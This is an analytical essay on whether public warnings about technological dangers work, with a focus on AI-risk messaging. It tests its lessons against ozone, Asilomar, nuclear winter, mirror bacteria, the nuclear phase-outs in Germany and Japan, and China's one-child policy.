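Checking numbers alone at a computer is also a poor model of politics, where passing on a message can be useful in itself. Someone who shares a warning about AI may reach a journalist or legislator who can act on it. But if gloomy messages spread easily and do not make people work harder, a society could talk a lot about a danger and do little about it. Sharing also starts the cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe.

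### A film about nuclear war

People in experiments usually see a warning for a few minutes, and nobody around them is discussing it. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, says the film succeeded in changing both public opinion and policy.

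Research from the time suggests a smaller effect on opinion. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast. They reported in 1985 that the film had made nuclear war more prominent in their minds but had only limited effects on their views on defence policy.

Hardly anyone in 1983 thought that a nuclear war would be harmless, and both the people who wanted fewer missiles and the people who wanted more believed their policy would prevent one. A film that made war look even worse therefore gave both groups another reason to keep their view. Warnings about AI could have the same problem, since someone who fears a dangerous AI may want to halt development or may want their own country to build it first.

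Before-and-after interviews can also miss part of a film's influence. Newspapers and politicians had argued about *The Day After* for weeks before it aired, so the film may have affected people who never watched it, and some opinions may have changed before the first interview.

Trippenbach and colleagues think the film had an advantage over stories about AI. By 1983 nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War, but nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

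### Can extreme critics help moderate ones?

A critic who persuades few people may still make other critics look more reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical flank, a more extreme group that used tactics such as destroying property. Next to the radical flank, the moderate group seemed less extreme, and participants identified with it more.

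Radical demands did not have this effect without radical tactics. A call to halt all AI development may therefore do little to make a law on safety testing look moderate if the people calling for the halt protest peacefully. Critics could not copy the radical tactics without doing harm themselves. The experiments also measured support for a moderate group, not whether a law passed. They did not vary how frightening anyone's predictions were, so they do not show that extreme forecasts make milder ones more believable.

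### Do extinction stories hide present harms?

Lennard and Kayser-Bril suspect that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

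The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them.

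The second experiment gave a hint of distraction: people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, 4,800 people each rated every harm on the list, and the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Judging by the reported figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. One batch of extinction headlines therefore probably distracts individuals very little, if at all, though years of them might have a different effect.

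However, the complaint about distraction is largely about money and official attention. The experiments did not measure these, so the claim that warnings distract institutions remains untested. A participant could give extinction, job losses and fake videos the highest rating all at once, but a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year and spends four on extinction has only six left for everything else.

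Testing whether warnings about extinction divert money from AI's present harms would take some care, because alarm can also increase total spending. Suppose a government spends $10 million a year on studying present harms and nothing on extinction. After a wave of warnings, it spends $30 million, divided equally between the two. Research on present harms now gets half the budget instead of all of it, but receives $5 million more. A researcher would need to know how much each subject received and estimate what it would have received without the warnings.

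### An evening at Harvard

Headlines persuade people less than an hour of argument does. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

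The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the one above, so it would have jumped 20 points even if the people in the middle had only gone from 59% to 61%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

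Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This resembles the experiment with the invented drug, in which people without earlier opinions were easy to influence. It may also help explain why months of debate barely moved the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, many of whom had probably heard the main arguments before.

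The audience was far from typical, since people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. The matched results include only about half of the roughly 180 people who came. When researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, without the assumption that companies would be unimpeded, the median answer was 5%. The two people who wrote the study also took part in the event, and some attendees may have given higher answers because they had just heard Soares make his case.

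There was no control group and no later survey, so nobody knows how much of the change came from his arguments or whether it lasted a week. Researchers could test this better by admitting people by lottery and questioning both the winners and the losers a month later. They could also ask whether people had done anything, such as writing to a politician.

### Jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but advise campaigners not to lead with that risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall,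 but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well but cannot measure how strong any of them is. One of the 18 would have come first even if none would have persuaded anyone to sign a petition. People were also guessing what would motivate them, rather than deciding whether to sign a real petition. With only three messages for each theme, one bad message can make a whole theme look weak. A single message about an AI therapist pulled the average for mental health from about zero to well below it. A better message about extinction might also have scored higher.

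The paper's focus groups also cast doubt on its winner. Participants cared a lot about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute the poor result on extinction to terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions and found support for none of them. Fear appeals that mentioned death worked about as well as those that did not.

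Their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, is more plausible. In a 1965 experiment from Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, a stronger threat to listeners' families changed their attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations, while a stronger threat to the nation had almost no effect. But each of those comparisons involved fewer than 30 men, and a stronger threat to the listeners themselves seemed to backfire.

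Internet search data are consistent with the message test. Searches for "AI extinction" rose but stayed low in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence warning signed by leading researchers and executives. In August 2025, after news reports about the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. However, searching for a subject takes much less commitment than campaigning about it.

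Even if concrete harms mobilise more people, the result may not be the laws these writers want. They hope anger about chatbots will produce safety tests, outside audits and legal liability, which would also help prevent catastrophes. They admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. The problem seems worse for jobs, their most successful theme. A government that wanted to protect workers might pay for retraining or tax automation, and neither policy would reveal whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

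It may also be dishonest for a campaigner who fears extinction to talk only about jobs because jobs poll better. Such a campaigner resembles the stealth advocates whom Pielke criticises. The objection does not apply to a campaigner who cares about both issues and says so.

### What polls can and cannot measure

Polls about AI give very different impressions depending on whether they ask about concern, priority or action. In various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. A similar share, 57%, were worried about its effect on jobs in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues describe. But when Americans chose the messages most likely to make them act, jobs came first and existential risk last.

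How much priority people give to AI risk depends heavily on how the question is worded. According to the Center for AI Safety's statement, reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At the Harvard event, 93% of the matched participants agreed before Soares spoke. The statement is easy to accept because people can agree with it without putting AI ahead of anything else. When people in the five-country survey ranked problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

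The same difficulty arises in measuring the effect of the warnings in September 2026, when several AI executives called for a slowdown. Politico, CBS, Quinnipiac and YouGov all polled on AI that month, but comparing one pollster's figure with an earlier figure from another cannot show a trend, because a change in the question can move the answer by more than any warning would. It is safest to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who called AI's effect negative was 36% in August and 39% in September.

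That is a small change. With 1,000 randomly chosen people in each poll, sampling error alone could produce a difference of up to about four points in either direction, and a three-point rise would be statistically significant only with about 2,000 or more in each. Even a real rise might have had other causes, such as growing opposition to data centres or news about job losses. The question was also about AI's effect in general, so someone who had never heard the warnings of extinction could have answered "negative" because a chatbot had replaced a colleague.

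A small change in opinion can still matter if it includes people who will act. Suppose a legislator represents 500,000 adults. A rise of three percentage points means that 15,000 more of them think AI's effect is negative, but the legislator may never notice if they all stay silent. The legislator would be much more likely to notice 500 letters from people who were already worried. To find out whether warnings prompt people to act, researchers would have to count letters, donations and new members of campaign groups, as Trippenbach and colleagues partly recommend for future work.

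## Warnings that were followed by restraint

In the mid-1970s, many Americans stopped buying spray cans because two chemists had warned that the gas inside them was destroying the ozone layer. By 1990 governments had agreed to stop making the gas altogether. Restraint also followed warnings about genetic engineering, nuclear war and mirror-image bacteria, but in those cases it is harder to say whether the warnings caused the restraint and whether the dangers were real.

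### Ozone

The gas was a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, a type of chemical first adopted for safety. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* describes how CFCs replaced refrigerants that could burn, corrode or kill, and reports that annual sales of spray cans containing them had reached 2.3 billion by 1968. CFCs are safe to handle because they react with almost nothing.

In 1974 Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, explained why this stability was also a danger. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light knocks off a chlorine atom. The chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from much of that light:

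Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more people would get skin cancer. Molina and Rowland soon called for an end to the release of CFCs.

Other scientists could check each step in this chain separately. Chemists measured the reactions in laboratories, and researchers sent up instruments on balloons to look for CFCs at the predicted heights. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said the theory was unproven and bought newspaper advertisements asking for more research, though it promised to stop production if reliable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. It had some reason for doubt, because the US National Academy of Sciences' estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and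 4% in 1984 as chemists revised their reaction rates.

Spray cans were easy to give up, because other propellants cost little and a roll-on deodorant works just as well. Johnson Wax, a large American manufacturer, stopped using CFCs in 1975. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. World output of the two main CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year before the warning, but manufacturers reported slightly lower output in 1985 than in 1974. If output had grown by even 5% a year, it would have been about 70% higher by 1985. Recession accounts for part of the difference, but consumer choices and the bans probably account for much of it.

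This success didn't last. Manufacturers found growing markets for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronics, and DuPont stopped looking for substitutes around 1980. Then in May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40%. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", which forms because cloud particles in the extreme cold speed up the release of reactive chlorine. The critics had been right that chlorine could destroy ozone, but they had badly underestimated how much.

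In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators agreed to leave it out of their formal discussions. Two weeks after the signing, researchers announced aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine. The original treaty therefore rested largely on a forecast, although every negotiator knew about the hole. The measurements had more influence on later decisions. In 1988 DuPont promised to end CFC production, and in 1990 governments turned the halving into a complete phase-out.

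*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) modelled an atmosphere in which CFC use kept growing by 3% a year, to find out what the Montreal Protocol had prevented. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell to nearly zero by 2058, and by 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. The geology blog post *It's official* notes that the model left out the effect of the extra CFCs on sea temperatures, even though CFCs are strong greenhouse gases.

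These figures are a good estimate of what CFCs could have done, but they exaggerate what the critics achieved, because in the model nobody reacts for 80 years. The British station had measured ozone since the 1950s and would have found the hole without any warning. Other chemists were studying chlorine in the stratosphere by 1974, so somebody would probably have identified the cause within a few years. A delay of perhaps ten years is more realistic. At 3% growth, annual emissions would have been about a third higher when the cuts began, and many of the extra CFCs would have stayed in the air for most of a century. The critics also saved time after 1985, since they had already worked out most of the chemistry and governments were negotiating.

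The prospect of a treaty made substitutes for CFCs worth developing. DuPont dropped its research on them when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The substitutes also made the treaty easier for companies to accept, since DuPont expected to profit from selling them at a higher price than CFCs.

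By the measure in the first section, adopting the Montreal Protocol was a much better decision than doing nothing. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the country's costs at tens of billions of dollars and its benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at trillions. Richard Stolarski, who had studied chlorine's effect on ozone in the early 1970s, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't thought the protocol would work as well as it has.

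### Asilomar

The biologists doing genetic engineering were the first to warn about it. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing a combination called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

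In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. Scientists seem to have complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed that experiments with a higher estimated risk needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and that scientists should not yet do the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these principles into detailed rules in 1976.

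The rules inconvenienced researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, while its competitors at Genentech avoided the rules by using synthetic DNA. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

Meanwhile researchers tested the danger and found that laboratory strains of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. In 1979 government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health had already begun relaxing its rules, and by the early 1980s it exempted most experiments from them.

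Probably nobody would have come to harm without Asilomar, since decades of recombinant DNA work have produced no known epidemic, and by that standard it was a false alarm. The decision still looks sensible given what people knew in 1974, because the complete pause lasted only about eight months and officials removed the later restrictions as evidence came in. This closely fits Collingridge's view that mistakes should be easy to undo. The scientists' restraint may also have spared them more burdensome legislation, as Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and passed none.

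The narrow agenda helped the meeting reach agreement in four days, but it also drew criticism. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the organisers excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and so discussed "the means, not the ends". Weiner describes the agenda fairly, and the biologists had no special right to decide whether to alter human genes, which is a question for everyone. But they knew more than anyone else about whether the bacteria might escape, and they might not have reached agreement even on that if they had tried to settle both questions.

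### Nuclear winter

In the autumn of 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues announced that a nuclear war could freeze much of the planet, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. The RAND study *Nuclear Winter Implications for U.S. and Soviet Nuclear Strategy* notes that Sagan's group expected such effects even from some relatively small wars.

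Sagan (1983) drew a policy from this finding in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought a war using more than roughly 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads might collapse the climate, and he wanted the superpowers, which had tens of thousands of warheads, to cut their arsenals below that level. He expected resistance, partly because officials might take the finding as a rebuke for having built so many.

Sagan's team modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans, winds or seasons. When other scientists added these, the predicted cooling shrank, because oceans hold heat and winds carry it inland. Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller, told Retro Report that the global models gave nothing like Sagan's result. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider estimated a summer cooling of roughly 10 to 15°C, which would still ruin harvests, but suggested that the result was more like autumn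 than winter. Since 2007, newer models have suggested that the soot could stay up for years, but scientists dispute how much of it burning cities would produce, and nobody can test that directly.

Some evidence suggests that the warning reached the people who controlled the weapons. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had testified that the warning increased his concern about nuclear war. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Gorbachev also told President Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence. Reagan said in a 1985 interview that such a war might have no winner, and compared it to the volcanic eruptions that had once brought snow in July.

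But Reagan said this while arguing for his missile defence programme, which Sagan opposed. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found this was typical. Hawks used the nuclear winter findings to argue for missile defence and new weapons, and doves used them to argue for arms control. *The Day After* had much the same effect on viewers' opinions about defence. NTI (2023) adds that some American defence officials worried the theory would make nuclear threats less credible.

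Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated their medium-range missiles, and deeper cuts followed. Gorbachev had many other reasons to want cuts, including a failing economy and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. A politician who later credits scientists is also giving a flattering account of his own motives. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues from interviews with Reagan-era officials that they listened to critics of the arms race, but those critics included a mass movement that was well under way before the warnings about nuclear winter. The cuts would probably have happened without Sagan's warning, though it may have strengthened Gorbachev's resolve.

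The journalist Andrew Revkin told The World (2016) that the theory of nuclear winter "already did the job in a sort of way" by the time it had softened into "nuclear autumn". If he is right, an overstated forecast helped bring about a good result, which would count against the view that critics need to be accurate. But the evidence of the forecast's influence is too thin to support much of a lesson.

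### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can build one yet, and in December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues asked in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody ever do so.

Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shape. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat, since many nutrients also have a handedness, but *E. coli* can grow well on nutrients without one.

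Some of the 38 scientists who signed the warning had hoped to create a mirror cell themselves, and most had initially doubted that one could be very dangerous. They asked funders to refuse any project to make mirror organisms, and wanted steps to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

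Researchers responded before governments did. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that by early 2026 several American funders had ruled out such work and a UNESCO committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium.

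Official bodies followed in 2026. In February, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) described catastrophic harm as plausible and the benefits as few. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommended a global forum to agree on red lines. The firmest commitment came in July, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for a category of dangerous biological research that, according to a footnote in the policy, includes creating mirror organisms. The policy carries out an earlier presidential order on risky biological research, so the critics benefited from a broader campaign.

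These commitments have gaps. The American policy does not ban privately funded work, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that no binding global ban exists. Scientists also disagree about where to stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make useful molecules cheaper to produce, but it would also bring scientists closer to being able to make a mirror bacterium.

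Some experts doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington said that they would compete badly and would not survive well. Ireland reports that few antibiotics would be likely to work against them, but that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a meeting of 125 biosafety officers, scientists and policy staff, where 27% wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure.

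Ellington may well be right, but restraint could still be worthwhile. If giving up mirror bacteria meant losing $1 billion in benefits, and their escape would cause $10 trillion in damage, restraint would be worthwhile if the chance of an escape was above 1 in 10,000. Little would be lost because chemists can make mirror molecules without the bacteria. A ban on mirror ribosomes would sacrifice more, so it would require better evidence. Researchers can test how immune systems react to mirror molecules without building any organism.

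The restraint cannot have prevented a disaster yet, since most estimates put the first mirror bacterium 10 to 30 years away. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report behind the warning concluded that well-meaning research would probably have led to a mirror bacterium if nobody had raised serious concerns. That is plausible, given the money already spent, but the people who made this judgement were the same people who gave the warning.

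### Four features

| | Could others check the mechanism? | Did the critics have inside knowledge? | Was the request narrow? | Was there a cheap alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | Yes, in laboratories and in the air | Of the chemistry, but not of the industry | Yes, one family of chemicals | Yes for sprays, later for other uses |
| **Asilomar** | Yes, within a few years | Yes | Yes, two types of experiment | Yes, safer laboratories and weakened bacteria |
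| **Nuclear winter** | Only partly, with models | Of the atmosphere, but not of military planning | No, very deep cuts in arsenals | No |
| **Mirror bacteria** | Partly, using mirror molecules | Yes | Mostly | Yes, chemical synthesis |

The warning about nuclear winter lacked most of these features, and its influence is also the most doubtful. This pattern makes sense because governments and scientists give up something more readily when they lose little by it. Warnings may therefore have the most impressive record where the requests were easiest to grant. Critics can make a narrow request and explain a mechanism in steps that others can test, but they can't create a cheap alternative. Regulators sometimes can, by giving companies a reason to develop one, as with CFCs.

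These four successes were chosen because restraint followed, so they cannot show how often warnings work. Estimating that would also require counting the warnings that had the same features but failed, and at least one is well known. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Doctors already knew that lead was toxic, the request concerned a single additive, and engineers at General Motors knew that alcohol could do the same job. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and Americans burned leaded petrol for another half-century. Henderson lacked a long series of measurements, like the Antarctic ozone record, that could have shown the damage as it grew.

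## Decisions where alarm may have cost more than it saved

Governments ignored Henderson's warning about lead, which went on to poison people for decades. Heeding a warning can also do harm, as Wildavsky and Sunstein argued. Opponents of alarm often cite nuclear plant closures, China's one-child policy and the long delay in introducing vitamin-enriched rice.

### Coal in place of reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days the German government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline, and by the end of May it had decided to close all 17 by 2022. Nuclear power had been supplying about a quarter of Germany's electricity.

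Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated which sources replaced the lost nuclear power. They trained a computer model on the hourly output of individual power plants from 2015 to 2017 to predict how much each plant would run given demand, weather and fuel prices. Then they ran it twice for 2010 to 2017, once with the real closures and once as if the ten reactors closed by 2017 had kept running at 80% of capacity. The difference between the two runs indicated that hard coal supplied more than half of the missing electricity, and that imports and gas supplied most of the rest.

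They estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year by multiplying the extra fuel each plant burned by its recorded emissions rate, then applying earlier research on how pollution from large European coal plants affects health. They valued each death at $7.9 million, a figure based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $790 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7.9 million to prevent one expected death.

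| Effect of the closures | Cost per year, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| **Deaths from air pollution** | 8.7 |
| **Damage to the climate** | 1.8 |
| **Higher cost of running power plants** | 1.6 |
| **Illness from air pollution** | 0.2 |
| **Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste** | −0.2 |

The total of about $12 billion depends heavily on the first row. Valuing a death at $3 million instead cuts the total to $6.4 billion, and a separate calculation using data from air-quality monitors near the plants put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion. Jarvis and his co-authors (2022) gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the final version.

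If the reactors had stayed open, Germany's new wind and solar power could have replaced coal. Defenders of the phase-out, such as the magazine Dollars & Sense, note that output from fossil fuels stayed roughly constant after 2011 while renewable energy grew. A better argument for the phase-out is that the closures themselves encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power. Jarvis and his colleagues tested this in their working paper by assuming that the closures led to an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year, about 5% of the country's output. This lowered their estimate of the phase-out's annual cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

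The closures appear to have been poor value as insurance against an accident. At $12 billion a year, closing the reactors early would cost about $250 billion by 2032. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is $750 billion, so the closures would pay for themselves only if the reactors would otherwise have had at least a one-in-three chance of an accident that size. The working paper cites research suggesting a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, which implies a chance of about 1% at most over the period.

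The lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, reduces the required chance to about 10%. Much of Fukushima's fallout blew out to sea, so an accident in the middle of Germany might cost far more. If it cost ten times as much, the required chance would be about 1%. The phase-out therefore roughly breaks even if the lowest cost estimate and the highest accident rate are correct and the accident would be much worse than Fukushima. A society that especially fears ruin might still choose the phase-out, but it would need to know the cost.

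### Cold homes in Japan

Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because electricity became more expensive. Power companies had to import fossil fuels, and prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014, the price rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had got 28% of its electricity from reactors, and by 15% in Chugoku, which had got 3%.

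The researchers used these differences to compare cities. A 10% rise in price led households to use about 3% less electricity. Most homes in Japan rely on electricity for heating, and freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. The researchers attributed 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 to the higher prices in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total was over 4,500.

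The national figure is less certain than the figure for the cities. Prices affected deaths only when the temperature was below 0°C, which happens for about 2,000 hours a year in the northern city of Sapporo and about 43 in the cities of the Tokyo region. The result still held when the researchers left out the north, where more people heat with gas or kerosene.

Neidell and his colleagues compare these deaths with the accident's toll, which they put at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. But the closures could only have prevented further accidents, so they should be judged by those. To prevent as many deaths as they caused, they would have had to avert more than three accidents like Fukushima in four years. They very probably did not, though a full comparison would also count the land such accidents make uninhabitable and the cost of cleaning up. Japan had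 good reason to stop its reactors long enough to check their tsunami defences, but apart from two that ran from July 2012 to September 2013, none restarted until August 2015.

### Critics or accidents?

Critics of nuclear power were not responsible for everything that followed Fukushima. German campaigners had been losing ground before the accident, since Angela Merkel's government had just extended the life of the newest reactors into the 2030s. An accident of that size would have frightened people even without a campaign against nuclear power.

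But France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident. Germans had been protesting against nuclear plants since the 1970s, and a government that included the Green Party had already negotiated a complete phase-out, also due to end around 2022. After Fukushima, about 250,000 people joined protests, and Merkel returned to a version of that plan. The accident seems to explain why Germany acted in 2011, but its choice to close every reactor was due in large part to the long campaign.

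Companies that sold rival fuels may also have contributed to the slowdown in nuclear construction after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that the slowdown came mainly from delays in democracies, especially those with large fossil fuel reserves. Countries then kept older, less safe plants running for longer. In the United States, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that campaign donations from fossil fuel interests rose after Chernobyl and became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. These findings don't prove that the donations changed anyone's vote, but they suggest that companies selling one technology can profit from alarm about another.

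### One child per couple

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for an international group called the Club of Rome, used a computer model to warn that growth in population and industry would end in collapse within about a century. In *A missile scientist and the "Limits to Growth"*, the British writer Matt Ridley blames such thinking for part of the suffering that China's one-child policy caused.

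This charge draws on the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who argues in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) that the policy's core ideas came from Western science. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) follows Song Jian, a leading Chinese missile scientist. According to a passage by Greenhalgh quoted in *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, Song attended a 1978 congress of control engineers in Helsinki, where the discussions were linked to the Club of Rome's work. He adapted these ideas for China and helped persuade its leaders.

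Song's group worked out the births needed to reach a target population much as a missile engineer works out the steering needed to reach a target. They decided that China, which had nearly a billion people, should have 700 million or fewer by about 2080, and calculated that women would need to have closer to one child each than two. When couples have one child, each generation is about half the size of the one before.

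Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, accept that these projections gave the policy a scientific-sounding justification, but they show that Chinese officials were already forcing people to limit births in the early 1970s, with a maximum of two children in cities and three in the countryside. Fertility fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, at least 70% of the total fall up to 2015. The leaders also began to consider a one-child rule in 1978, before Song's group produced its projections, because they wanted income per person to grow faster.

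The warning may therefore have helped China's leaders choose a limit of one child over two, though it probably didn't give them the idea of controlling births. *The Limits to Growth* did not recommend a one-child limit. Its scenario for a stable world assumed an average of two children per family, with effective contraception for everyone.

China's one-child policy did enormous harm. In 1983 alone, officials and doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many of them forced. The benefit is much harder to find, since fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s instead of falling steadily. Chinese officials have said the policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and his colleagues trace this figure to a study that extended the slow fall in the birth rate between 1950 and 1970 in a straight line and counted any shortfall below that line as prevented births. The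 study estimated that 338 million births were prevented between 1970 and 1998. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and credited the one-child policy, which began only in 1980.

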